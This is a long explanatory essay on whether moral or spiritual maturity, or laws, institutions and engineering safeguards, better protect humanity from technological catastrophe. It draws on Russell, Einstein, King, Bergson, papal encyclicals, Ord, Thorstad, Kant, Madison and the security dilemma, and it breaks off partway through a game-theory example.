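# Can moral or spiritual maturity protect a technological society from its own technology?

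## What the claim says and what it would have to show

The maturity claim is the view that technological catastrophe is mainly a failure of values or wisdom, and that moral or spiritual growth is the main protection against it. Religious thinkers, philosophers and scientists have defended it, usually arguing that human power over nature has grown much faster than the wisdom to use it. Life Itself, an organisation that collects such statements, calls this supposed mismatch the *Wisdom Gap*. The rival view, the safeguards claim, is that laws, institutions and technical safety measures are the main protection, whatever people's character. Its defenders point out that decent people also start wars, misread instruments and lose control of what they build.

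Both sides are arguing about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse or loss of prospects from which humanity never recovers. Extinction alone would make a poor definition. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe lies in dying out too early. A civilization can also lose its future while people live on. *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2020), describes one such case, a worldwide tyranny that surveillance technology makes permanent. A war that kills millions is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors can rebuild, and nearly everything anyone has observed about morals and technology concerns these smaller disasters.

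### How the bomb changed an old complaint

People complained that cleverness doesn't guarantee goodness long before nuclear weapons existed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) gave the complaint a modern form in *Icarus or The Future of Science*. He argued that science lets the powerful carry out their purposes more fully, and so does harm whenever those purposes are bad. He compared the human instincts of power and rivalry to a dog's appetite, which kept its wolf ancestors alive when food was scarce but makes dogs overeat when food is easy to get. Russell already feared for civilization, but he was thinking of industrial war between nations.

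On 25 April 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, briefed President Truman on the atomic bomb from a memorandum later printed in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson 1947). In it he warned that the world's moral advancement lagged so far behind its technical development that the weapon might completely destroy modern civilization. On 16 July, the day of the first atomic test, Truman drove through the ruins of Berlin and wrote in his diary that he feared machines were ahead of morals by some centuries. He was applying an old complaint to Hitler's war, and the entry, which American Heritage printed in *Truman At Potsdam*, does not mention the bomb.

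Within a year Albert Einstein had made it a claim about survival. In May 1946 he asked several hundred prominent Americans for $200,000 to spread the message that humanity needed a new type of thinking to survive (New York Times, *Atomic Education Urged by Einstein*, 1946). The hydrogen bomb then extended the danger from cities to the whole species. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by Einstein, Russell and nine scientists, warned that fallout from a war with such bombs might end the human race. It was the founding text of the Pugwash movement against nuclear war. In his Nobel lecture, *The quest for peace and justice* (1964), Martin Luther King Jr. traced racial injustice, poverty and war to a single moral and spiritual "lag" and said that humanity had to eliminate it to survive. The astronomer Carl Sagan, Ord and Pope Leo XIV have since made versions of the same argument.

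None of the founders trusted moral growth alone. In a 1946 interview, *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, Einstein called a world authority necessary for survival and said that the only defence lay in law and order, but he also complained that people put too much faith in treaties and "mechanisms". In his memorandum, Stimson moved directly from morals to inspection and foresaw controls more thorough than any government had contemplated. King credited a Supreme Court ruling with dealing a death blow to legal segregation, and was pleasantly surprised at how widely the South was obeying the new Civil Rights Act. On disarmament, he thought governments would lack the will, courage and insight to deal with its complexities until people had undergone a spiritual change.

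For Einstein and King, then, maturity supplies the will to build the institutions. This brings the maturity claim closer to the safeguards claim, and makes the dispute between them harder to settle. A treaty that holds is evidence for the safeguards claim, because the treaty provided the protection, and for the maturity claim, because people had to want the treaty. The mathematician John von Neumann broke more clearly with the maturity claim in a 1955 essay that Life Itself excerpts. He held that the crisis arose because technology had outgrown the size of the earth and its political organisation, not because of human error, so better people would still have faced the limits of a small earth.

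### What spiritual maturity means

Contemplative and religious traditions disagree about God, rebirth and the soul, but they overlap a good deal in what they hope a person will become: less egoistic, compassionate toward more people, capable of self-restraint and ready to accept limits. King described a love that reaches beyond tribe, race, class and nation, and attributed the idea to Hindus, Muslims, Christians, Jews and Buddhists. Pope Francis wrote in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'* that humanity lacks a spirituality able to set limits and teach self-restraint.

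Russell described the same ideal of growth in secular terms in *Knowledge and Wisdom*. An infant feels only its own hunger and discomfort, and people become wiser as their thoughts and feelings grow less personal and they give distant things their due weight. Maturity in this sense is a matter of degree, since Russell thought that nobody could become completely impartial and that anyone who did would hardly be able to stay alive.

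Wisdom differs from intelligence. In Russell's example, a physicist may study the atom out of pure curiosity and so give "powerful lunatics" the means of destroying the human race. According to *The Intelligent Attitude*, most psychological models of wisdom include attitudes as well as abilities, while the dominant models of intelligence leave attitudes out. One theory in that paper holds that wise people seek a common good, weigh their own interests against those of others over the short and the long term, and know what they do not know. *Wisdom in the digital age* describes a survey in which the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked wisdom researchers how they define and measure wisdom. The most common elements were moral aspirations and a set of mental habits that includes weighing several viewpoints and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge.

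Maturity also takes more than obeying rules. *Intelligence and Moral Development*, a review of the psychological literature, holds that besides understanding the rules, a person must notice what is ethically at stake, think of several possible responses and carry out the best one. These abilities matter especially with new technology, because it tends to arrive before anyone has written rules for it.

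Researchers can't observe maturity directly, so they use stand-ins, some of which are questionnaires about spirituality. *Development of Specific Aspects of Spirituality during a 6-Month Intensive Yoga Practice* uses one whose designers asked Christians, Muslims, Jews, Buddhists, Bahá'ís and atheists what spirituality meant to them. Of its 25 items, nine concern prayer and trust in God, seven concern the search for insight, and four concern beliefs such as rebirth. Only the other five concern compassion, generosity and conscious dealings with others, so a devout respondent could score low on these and high on the rest.

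A second scale raises a different doubt, which is that some of what the traditions prize may be temperament, and so may be hard to teach. According to *Measures of spiritual and transpersonal constructs for use in yoga research*, the psychologist Ralph Piedmont started with 65 items and dropped 41 that did not separate spirituality from ordinary personality. The remaining 24 measure connectedness, universality and fulfilment in prayer. Piedmont's religious experts had also named tolerance of paradox and a nonjudgmental outlook, but these ended up without a scale of their own.

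Questionnaires are also limited because people's values may not show in their behaviour, as *A Review on Research and Evaluation Methods for Investigating Self-Transcendence* points out. Experimenters therefore record whether people respond to suffering with compassion, hold back from a shared resource, or give time and money to strangers (prosocial behaviour). Such acts are easier to verify than an inner state, but they are small and low-stakes, unlike a decision about a weapons programme.

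### How strong a claim

People who say that humanity must grow up may mean that maturity is sufficient for safety, that it is necessary, or only that it lowers the risk. Each claim needs different evidence.

If maturity is sufficient, a mature enough society is safe without further protection. Russell played with this idea in *Icarus*, where a secret society of physiologists kidnaps the world's rulers on a given day, injects them with a substance that makes them benevolent, and so brings about a golden age. He objected that physiologists who were not already kindly would never do this, and would instead earn titles and fortunes by making army recruits ferocious. His objection concerns how an unkind world could become kind, but even benevolent rulers could make a fatal mistake, which the story does not consider. To show that maturity is sufficient, one would have to rule out every catastrophe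 that well-meaning people could cause, and a single plausible example is enough to refute the claim.

King made a claim of necessity, that humanity will not survive without moral growth. Russell came close to this claim in *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), writing that the human race had survived so far through ignorance and incompetence, and could not count on survival once it combined knowledge with folly. A society that stayed safe permanently without improving its morals would refute the claim. Nobody can point to one, and humanity's survival since 1945 is weak evidence that it has been safe. If the chance of catastrophe had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through 81 years would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44 percent, so humanity could easily have reached 2026 under a danger that no one would knowingly accept. The necessity claim also doesn't specify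 how much moral growth is enough. King asked for growth of the soul in proportion to material power, but the two have no common unit.

The modest version is that more maturity lowers risk somewhat, other things being equal. Ordinary evidence can support or undermine this version, but its defenders have to show how large the effect is and whether the same effort would reduce risk more if it went into inspectors or fail-safes. More maturity might even raise risk, because if only scrupulous people refuse dangerous work, they leave it to others with fewer scruples.

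### Whose maturity

Einstein addressed ordinary people. He said that negotiators in New York, Paris and Moscow ultimately depended on decisions made in the village square, so people there had to learn the facts of atomic energy first. This is the most democratic form of the maturity claim and the most demanding, since it involves changing millions of people.

Changing the convictions of a few leaders or experts would be a smaller task. The committee that advised on the use of the atomic bomb had eight members, including Stimson, its chairman. It unanimously recommended using the bomb against Japan without prior warning of its nature, though one member later dissented. Four physicists advising the committee reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, but also disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems. If these dozen people had held different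 convictions, their advice might have changed, but Truman would still have had to accept it. Successors could also undo whatever such a small group changed.

A culture can also be mature or immature, depending on what its members admire and what they find unthinkable. Russell denied that kind individuals add up to a kind culture. He argued that modern organisation weakens private passions and strengthens collective ones, and that the strongest collective passions are hatred and rivalry toward other groups.

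Finally, an institution may act wisely although its members are ordinary. Russell pointed out that it has to, because reformers imagine that people like themselves will run the new arrangements, and then the average citizen takes over. The physicist Max Tegmark (2016), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, uses "wisdom" broadly enough to cover seat belts, fire extinguishers, laws and economic incentives. On that usage, no evidence could distinguish the maturity claim from the safeguards claim. A workable test for separating them is whether the arrangement would still function if the people running it were no better than average. An automatic cut-off valve would still function, but an inspectorate that depends on officials refusing bribes needs some maturity in its officials, so its success is partly evidence for the maturity claim.

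### Four routes to catastrophe

How much maturity helps also depends on how the catastrophe comes about. Most of the cases that writers discuss follow one of four routes, which partly overlap with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's types of vulnerability.

A few people may destroy a civilization deliberately. In his memorandum, Stimson foresaw small nations "or even groups" building atomic bombs in secret. A modern example would be a sect that releases an engineered virus. The average level of maturity hardly matters here, because the danger comes from the worst few. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand people had the means and the wish, and that each had a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year. Disaster within the year would be almost certain. If moral growth dissuaded 99 percent of them, the remaining ten would still pose a risk of nearly 10 percent a year. Maturity would have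 to reach almost everyone, including the people least inclined to seek it.

Powers can end up in conflict or an arms race even when none of them is malicious. The United States built the atomic bomb because its leaders believed that Germany was ahead. Roosevelt spoke to Stimson many times about the weapon's catastrophic potential, but the work continued because the country was at war. Strategists call this a security dilemma, in which each side arms out of fear of the other and both become less safe. The Pugwash manifesto predicted that this would defeat any peacetime ban on hydrogen bombs, because once war broke out both sides would start making them for fear of losing to the other. It said a ban would still calm fears of surprise attack if each side believed that the other had carried it out sincerely. For maturity to offer protection here, both sides would need goodwill and each would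 have to be able to see it in the other, which is a reason to want inspectors even when both sides mean well.

Many small harms can add up, as in Tegmark's examples of overfishing and global warming. He explains both as bad Nash equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, although everyone would gain if all changed together. Here the average does matter, and partial progress helps. If half of all fishing crews halve their catch, the total falls by a quarter, provided the other crews don't take the fish left in the sea. Cutting back requires an unusual kind of compassion, because the victims are mostly distant or unborn and no single boat does visible damage.

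The last route is accident or loss of control. Tegmark counts more than a dozen times when the world came close to accidental nuclear war. A faulty sensor can still mislead a kind officer. Humility might help if it leads the officer to doubt an alarm, or an engineer to report a mistake and accept a delay. But people learned to handle fire and cars largely by making mistakes, and Tegmark worries that some technologies will not allow a second attempt. Advanced AI may be one of them. Its makers could have excellent intentions throughout and still lose the ability to correct a powerful system because of something none of them understood.

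## The argument that wisdom is what is missing

Thinkers who believe that humanity lacks wisdom more than it lacks safeguards start from Catholic theology, Buddhism, biology or astronomy, but most of them reason in roughly the same way:

1. Technology keeps increasing what people can do, including the harm they can do to themselves.
2. Whether they do that harm depends mainly on what they want, what they foresee and what they refuse to do.
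3. These capacities don't grow just because power grows, and they have fallen behind it.
4. People won't give the power up, and it will go on increasing.

The conclusion is that people will sooner or later ruin themselves unless those capacities grow too. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Defenders of the safeguards claim object to the word "mainly" in the second, because arms races and faulty sensors can also cause the harm. Those who accept the argument disagree mostly about the third premise, over why wisdom lags and what could make it catch up.

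### A body too large for its soul

In *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932), the French philosopher Henri Bergson explained the lag by describing a society's technology as an extension of its body. Many animals have tools built into their bodies, but humans have the intelligence to make them, so their tools work as artificial organs. By a stroke of luck, coal and oil had enlarged society's body enormously, while its soul stayed the same size and became too weak to guide it. Bergson attributed the social and international troubles of his time to this mismatch. He concluded that humanity needed new moral energy in proportion to its new physical energy, and he hoped it would come from mystics, by which he meant people who feel that they are instruments of a God who loves everyone equally.

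The gravest danger Bergson described was war. He thought that war came naturally to a species that owns things, and that science would soon allow one side to wipe out the other. To explain why people would ever become less greedy, he argued that opposed tendencies take turns in history, each going to excess before the other replaces it. Medieval Europe had idealised self-denial and modern Europe had pursued comfort, so a return to simpler living was possible, though not guaranteed. He advised against counting on a great mystic to appear. Without a spiritual reform, he thought, people would have to put up with more and more regulations, and an international body could not secure lasting peace without some power over national legislation. He believed a society needs such safeguards when it has not matured morally, and he expected them to be necessary.

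Catholic writers made a similar complaint after the Second World War, with more emphasis on upbringing. The theologian Romano Guardini wrote that nobody had trained the people of his time to use power well. In *Das Ende der Neuzeit*, Guardini (1950) described the virtues they would need. The first was a serious search for truth that looks behind the talk of progress and mastery over nature. The second was the courage to resist a chaos that grows inside human work itself, usually against public opinion. Pope Francis quoted Guardini's remark about training in *Laudato si'* and argued that this was because responsibility, values and conscience had not developed along with technology.

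Pope Paul VI made the argument to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, the kind of institution that the safeguards claim relies on. *Visit of Pope Paul VI to the FAO* (1970) records him praising its achievements over 25 years and saying, in a passage that later popes remembered, that people had taken millennia to dominate nature and now had to dominate their own domination. He warned that scientific, technical and economic advances would in the long run turn against humanity unless moral and social progress came with them. In a speech on the Vatican's website (1971), he applied this to village farming, saying that imported techniques would have only a short-lived effect unless patient education helped the villagers understand what was at stake. This claim about agricultural aid is plausible, but it is much narrower than the claim about humanity as a whole.

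Pope Leo XIV quoted both Guardini and Paul VI in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026 and devoted to artificial intelligence. He argues that AI, biotechnology and other new fields are helping to spread a "technocratic paradigm", the habit of deciding everything by efficiency, control and profit, and that they therefore require a new spiritual, ethical and political framework. He warns that without ethical and social progress to match the technology, people may end up having more without being more. He is mostly concerned here with domination, exclusion and the ranking of people by their output, and his argument doesn't depend on whether these harms would amount to an existential catastrophe.

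Leo also points out that AI developers only partly understand how their systems work, because they grow them rather than design every detail. In response, he asks for more scientific research and more moral and spiritual discernment. The research matters for preventing catastrophes caused by accidents or loss of control.

### What the encyclical asks for besides virtue

Leo's case rests on institutions as well as character. In paragraph 106 he writes that invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough, and he asks for robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users and a political system that doesn't abdicate its responsibility. He includes norms, safeguards and institutions among the things that have developed too slowly, so the wisdom gap he describes is partly institutional. He accepts that closing it may mean adopting AI more slowly. At the launch on 25 May he drew a comparison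 with nuclear weapons. In his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he said that every great technical power needs both moral discernment and public control.

Paragraph 107 is about whose wisdom should count. Many AI developers hope to make their systems safe through alignment, which means making a system pursue the aims and respect the limits its makers intend. Leo objects that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality, because their moral vision would become the invisible infrastructure of systems that everyone uses. He wants people to discuss these ethical frameworks openly and judge them by shared standards of justice. This counts against one version of the maturity claim, in which a few unusually wise developers keep everyone else safe. Even if the developers were wise, Leo would want other people to be able to question them and slow them down.

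The economist Daron Acemoglu welcomed the encyclical but found it incomplete. He published *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (2026) three days after the launch, and Arab News ran the full text as *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*. In it, he says that Leo is right to call for moral clarity and a serious debate, but that the conversation must go beyond exhortation to concrete choices. He names antitrust action against the dominant platforms, public investment in AI that complements people, regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rights for workers and citizens over their data. When the online magazine Social Europe reprinted the article in June, it added a list of "key insights". Read alone, the last item, that society should move beyond "moral exhortation" toward policy, makes him sound more dismissive of moral appeals than he is in the full text.

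Acemoglu's main complaint is that the AI industry tries to mimic people and automate their work, when it should build machines that do what people cannot. Part of his reasoning was that AI had yet to show genuine creativity. By August, according to Fortune (2026), he was praising the way AI models were producing mathematical proofs. That part of his reasoning is already out of date, but his worry that automation concentrates wealth doesn't depend on it.

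Acemoglu and Leo disagree less than Acemoglu's title suggests. Leo also wants regulation of data ownership and an end to monopoly control of AI, and he writes that ethical judgement must examine how designers build a system as well as how people use it. Acemoglu's proposals for governments are more specific, which is an advantage, but Leo is addressing the people who would have to want them carried out.

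### Science without wisdom

Other versions of the argument trace the lag to how societies organise science. In *Science at the Crossroads*, a 2005 lecture to neuroscientists, the Dalai Lama said that moral thinking had not kept up with the growth of knowledge and power, and that new findings now had implications for the survival of the human species. He argued that society could no longer simply produce knowledge and leave individuals to decide how to use it. He asked for a "secular ethics" of compassion, tolerance, consideration for others and responsible use of power, which people could accept whatever their religion.

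The remedy is mainly what makes this argument Buddhist. Buddhists have long held that the mind can change greatly, and they have developed meditation practices to cultivate compassion and insight. If they are right, wisdom lags because few people train for it. The Dalai Lama's version is easier to test than most because experimenters can train one group of people and compare it with another. But an experiment can't show whether the people who control dangerous technology would agree to the training.

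The British philosopher Nicholas Maxwell blames universities for the lack of wisdom. In *From Knowledge to Wisdom* (1984) and later work, he argues that humanity faces two great problems of learning: how to understand the universe and how to create a civilized world. Science solved the first in outline in the seventeenth century by finding a method that reliably produces knowledge. That success made the second urgent, because knowledge gives people the power to act, and without wisdom they use it to do harm as well as good. By wisdom he means the capacity to realize what is of value in life, for oneself and others, so it includes knowledge and technical skill.

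Maxwell thinks the Enlightenment went wrong by trying to build sciences of society instead of helping society learn how to solve its problems. He wants universities to put problems of living first, to propose and criticise possible actions, and to treat the pursuit of knowledge as part of that work. He offers a specific explanation of why wisdom has lagged and identifies who should act. But no country has rebuilt its universities on his plan, and professors who understood war or climate change better would still need someone in power to listen to them.

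Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that ethics was out of date. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he observed that earlier moral codes dealt with people who live near each other at the same time. Under those codes, a person who treated neighbours well did not need to consider the distant future. Modern technology has effects that reach across the planet, build up over generations and may be impossible to reverse. From this he derived a new duty to act so that the effects of one's actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. Because people's power to act exceeds their ability to predict the results, he also held that they should give more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones when the survival of humanity is at stake. He addressed the duty mainly to public policy, because private conduct is too small in scale.

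On this account, technology can do harm without anyone misusing it. Lewis Coyne stresses this in *An Unfit Future* (2018), which draws on Jonas to criticise a proposal to make people morally better by biomedical means. He is arguing against a reader of Jonas who took misuse to be the real danger. Coyne gives examples from his own life: factories and ships pollute somewhere else, his rubbish goes to a remote landfill, and the warming he helps to cause doesn't yet affect him. He also notes Jonas's speculation that a centrally planned economy would keep pushing technology forward even without a Cold War, because central planning itself needs efficient transport, communications and bureaucracy. If Jonas is right, the argument's fourth premise holds even in a world without greed or rivalry, and wisdom would have to include the ability to resist a steady pressure to develop technology, even when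 nobody in particular is applying it.

### Humanity as an adolescent

A third group of thinkers compares humanity to a person growing up. This comparison is central to the Bahá'í Faith, a religion that began in nineteenth-century Persia and teaches the oneness of humanity. *The Promise of World Peace*, published in 1985 by the religion's governing body, the Universal House of Justice, describes the human race as near the end of a turbulent adolescence. The House of Justice argues that banning nuclear weapons, poison gas or germ warfare would leave the root causes of war in place, because people would invent other ways to fight. It believes world order has to rest on a consciousness that humanity is one, but it also wants world institutions to express that consciousness.

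The statement calls world peace inevitable, leaving open whether people reach it by choice or only after unimaginable horrors. Bahá'ís base this confidence on their belief that God educates humanity in stages. But if humanity is certain to come of age, it will not go extinct first, so moral growth determines how much people suffer on the way rather than whether they survive.

In passages from *Pale Blue Dot* that the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, Sagan imagined the same story happening on many planets. Intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature and quickly gain the power to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations limit what they may do and get through this "time of perils", and others perish. He thought that a species that kept gaining power without wisdom would surely destroy itself. But he also held that every surviving civilization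 has to settle other worlds to stay alive, so even Sagan did not expect wisdom to be enough.

Ord compares humanity to a teenager, because a typical species lasts about a million years and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000. On the scale of a human life, politicians who think three four-year election cycles ahead are planning for about half a day. He argues that the danger must be mostly new, because a natural risk of even 1 percent a century would almost certainly have ended humanity already. (The chance of surviving 2,000 centuries at that rate is about two in a billion.) He estimates the risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 percent for the last century and about one in six for this one.

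Ord's remedy is a set of "civilizational virtues" that belong to humanity as a whole, including prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion, stewardship, gratitude, fairness, unity and solidarity. He treats humanity as a collective agent, and since groups can have properties that their members lack, humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not. His practical suggestions are institutional. They include the commissioner for future generations in Wales, who can demand answers from the government; a possible legislative chamber to represent people not yet born; and a "constitution for humanity" that would keep risk low and leave other choices open. If civilizational patience consists of arrangements like these, much of what Ord calls virtue is the same thing that defenders of the safeguards claim call safeguards. The remaining disagreement is over whether ordinary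 voters would create and keep these arrangements.

The comparison with a teenager is also weaker than it looks. Teenagers become more sensible partly because their brains mature on a biological schedule, and partly because adults restrain and teach them. Humanity has no known schedule for maturing and, outside religious belief, no one to fill the role of those adults. Humanity is young compared with the million-year lifespan of a typical species, but that is no reason to expect its judgement to improve.

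### How far the risk would have to fall

Thorstad's objection begins with how large an improvement wisdom would have to bring about. He mainly challenges a common pair of beliefs, that existential risk is very high now and that reducing it has astronomical value because the future could be so long. He shows that the first belief undermines the second. If the risk stayed at 20 percent every century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth only a tenth of a century of human life, because later dangers would probably destroy humanity anyway.

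The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose that the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, raises the chance of getting through the two dangerous centuries from 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) to 65.6 percent (0.82 × 0.8). On the far side is a future that would last about 1,000 centuries on average. An extra 1.6 percentage points of chance at 1,000 centuries is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is only 0.01 percent, the average future is about 10,000 centuries long, and the same effort is worth 160. (One sentence in Thorstad's text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but his formula and his table both give 16.)

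The value of that same cut falls quickly if the dangerous period lasts longer, as Thorstad's figures show, in centuries of human life:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The large values therefore require the risk to fall soon, by a factor of 200 or 2,000. A risk of 0.1 percent a century is about one in 100,000 a year. Thorstad complains that neither Sagan nor Ord says much about what becoming wise means, why humanity should be about to do it, or how it would reduce the risk so much. Bostrom once wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, with less prejudice and more thought about global risks. Thorstad finds this hope reasonable, but he thinks such moderate and familiar trends are much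 too weak to end the time of perils.

Thorstad then tests two of Ord's virtues, starting with unity. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the people a catastrophe would kill, while a united humanity would count them all. But Thorstad says that many nations already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, and that two contain over 15 percent. Uniting such nations would therefore multiply each one's stake in survival by at most about twenty. He considers this gain not negligible, but far smaller than the argument needs.

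The arithmetic is less favourable to him than he suggests. Only India and China have more than 5 percent of the world's people. The United States has about 4 percent and Russia less than 2, so unity would multiply the United States' stake by about 24 and Russia's by more than 50. The factor would be far larger for a company that considered only its own staff and shareholders, and Leo XIV points out that private companies now drive much of technological development. The limit of twenty also applies to how much an actor has to lose, not to how much danger there is. If a government valued survival twenty times as highly, it might cut the risk by half or by a factor of a thousand, depending on what its extra effort could achieve.

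The second virtue is patience. Thorstad agrees that citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make politics less short-sighted, and that such reforms have already drawn more attention to climate risks. He doubts that they can do enough. The sacrifices would have to be large and would mainly benefit people in the far future, and voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. Jonas had a similar worry and seriously considered whether an autocracy might be better at imposing such sacrifices. The objection about patience is stronger than the one about unity because it applies to Ord's idea that a collective can be wiser than its members, since the members of a democracy can vote out a government that is wiser than they are.

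### What a defender can answer

Other versions of the argument include some of the missing detail. Maxwell defines wisdom, and the Dalai Lama describes how to train it. Most defenders don't predict that wisdom will grow, so they don't have to explain why it would. They claim only that humanity will be in great danger if it doesn't. Bergson insisted that the future depends on what people choose, and Ord says that success is not inevitable. Thorstad needs a prediction because he is asking whether the future is likely to be long, but a warning can be correct even if nobody heeds it. Defenders must still explain how wisdom would reduce the danger.

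Thorstad treats unity as a way of making each nation care more about survival. His calculation leaves out that unity would also remove nations' reason to threaten each other. Two countries that trusted each other completely would have no use for missiles aimed at each other, whatever the size of their populations. The risk of conflict between states could therefore fall very far without any change in how much governments value the distant future. But this would not protect against a small group with an engineered virus.

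A small moral improvement can also reduce risk a lot. Sagan's successful civilizations survive because they limit what they do, and a limit can take effect all at once. Suppose a dangerous line of research will stop only if ten governments agree, and nine are willing. A small moral change in the tenth could then remove most of the danger. The ten would still need inspectors, and later governments would have to keep the agreement.

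Sustaining restraint is the hardest part. It would have to last for 1,000 centuries, and Buddhism, one of the oldest traditions of moral training, has lasted for about 25. Each generation would have to learn restraint again, while the knowledge of how to make the weapons remained in libraries. Thorstad is just as sceptical that institutions founded today will still be reducing risk in the very distant future. He also examines two other routes to lasting safety, economic growth and the settlement of space, and finds neither convincing. These candidates therefore fail, as wisdom does, to explain a 200-fold drop in risk.

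A defender can also give up the hope of lasting safety and keep the modest claim that more wisdom means less risk. In Thorstad's simplest model, halving the risk in every century, from 20 percent to 10, would raise humanity's expected future from four centuries to nine. Five more centuries of human life would be a large gain, though not an astronomical one, and its value doesn't depend on there being a time of perils. But the defender still needs evidence that moral growth can halve the risk, or reduce it at all, and neither Sagan nor Ord provides any.

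## The argument that institutions and engineering matter more

Defenders of the safeguards claim can accept that people might become wiser and still doubt that this would help much. Some argue that a well-designed state works even if its citizens are bad. Others describe how even good people could end up in an arms race, a reactor accident or a world run by a machine they can't control. These arguments come from different fields and don't depend on one another.

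### A republic of devils

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they could reason. He was answering the many contemporaries who thought that only angels could keep a republic going. Each devil wants laws because he needs them to survive, but secretly wants to exempt himself. The state must be organised so that these selfish wishes block one another and everyone behaves in public as though he had no bad intentions. Kant said that this requires founders to know how to set people's hostile inclinations against each other, not how to improve anyone. He thought that good morals develop under a good constitution, and that people shouldn't expect morals to produce one.

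Kant didn't think good rulers could substitute for a good constitution. He wrote in a footnote that nobody had ruled better than the Roman emperors Titus and Marcus Aurelius, yet Domitian succeeded Titus and Commodus succeeded Marcus Aurelius. People knew early on that both successors were unfit, and Kant held that a good constitution would have kept them from power.

James Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), described how such a constitution might work. He wanted the members of each branch of government to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no control over their pay. An official's ambition then gives him a reason to resist when another branch takes too much power. The states and the federal government also check each other. In a large country with many competing interests, a majority will rarely unite to oppress anyone. Madison called this "supplying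 by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives".

This design has three weaknesses when technology is dangerous. First, it relies on rival interests to protect people, but people not yet born have no vote, office or organisation through which to defend theirs. Second, Kant's devils accept laws because they want to survive, but Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, lack that motive. Third, the design works only within a state. Kant saw that states refuse to live under a common law as individuals do, so he settled for an alliance against war instead of a world republic, and he warned that hostile passions would constantly threaten to break up the alliance.

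Madison himself gave the usual reply to the argument that good institutions could govern even devils. In June 1788 he defended the proposed federal courts against opponents who assumed that Congress would do every mischief it could. He said in the speech, printed as *James Madison in the Virginia Convention*, that he did not expect "sublime virtue" from rulers, but he did expect voters to have enough virtue and intelligence to choose decent ones. He added that no theoretical checks could make a people secure if they had no virtue at all. This is consistent with his earlier essay, which called dependence on the people the primary control on government and the divided powers "auxiliary precautions". Madison also considered character in the design of institutions, and worried that an executive with an absolute veto might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions.

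Madison's answer succeeds against anyone who takes the devils literally. Legislators have to vote money for inspectors, inspectors have to report what they find, and a president who loses an election has to leave. Devils would do these things only while they expected to be punished for refusing, and another devil would have to do the punishing. But Madison was asking for virtue that he believed Virginians already had. His answer gives people a reason to fear moral decline, but it doesn't support the maturity claim, which requires that they become better than they are. Engineered viruses may require more of voters than federal courts did, but that would need separate evidence.

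### One aggressive neighbour

The American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler wondered why ten thousand years of civilization had done so little for human well-being if people kept choosing what seemed better to them. He argued in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984) that societies survive by being powerful, whether or not anyone likes living in them.

In the parable, which he later posted on OpEdNews as *The Selection for Power*, several tribes live within reach of one another. All can have peace if all choose it, but one wants to expand. It exterminates its first neighbour and takes the land, then conquers and absorbs the second. The third flees to somewhere poor and remote. The fourth stays independent, but only by arming and organising itself as the aggressor has done. In each case the aggressor's way of life spreads. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, who had renounced war, suffered something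 like the first two outcomes when invaders arrived in 1835.

Schmookler's argument shows why a rise in average morals may not last. Suppose there are 20 tribes, and each has a 95 percent chance of remaining peaceful for a generation. The chance that all 20 remain peaceful is 36 percent. If moral progress raises each tribe's chance to 99 percent, the chance for all 20 rises to 82 percent. But if every generation faces the same risk, the chance of getting through five generations without an aggressor is 37 percent.

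The parable leaves out a fifth possibility, that the peaceful tribes defend one another. They would still have to train fighters, and so would come to resemble the aggressor somewhat, but they wouldn't have to conquer anybody. Moral maturity can help here, because mutual trust would make such an alliance easier to form, but the tribes would still need the alliance. Schmookler allows that weaker societies can survive beside stronger ones for centuries. He also argues that only government can restrain power for the sake of other values, and that people will control their future only by designing systems that control power. This is close to Madison's position, but Schmookler is mainly concerned with relations between societies, where no such government exists.

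### Two countries that both want peace

Unlike Schmookler's story, which needs at least one aggressor, the security dilemma can start from fear alone. The political scientist John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) and traced it to the lack of any authority above groups that live side by side.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, analysed the problem with a game from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but one may still leave because he fears that another is about to.

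Two countries, A and B, can take the place of the hunters. Each cell of the table below gives the value of the outcome to A, then its value to B. The order of preference is Jervis's, but the sizes of the numbers are invented.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

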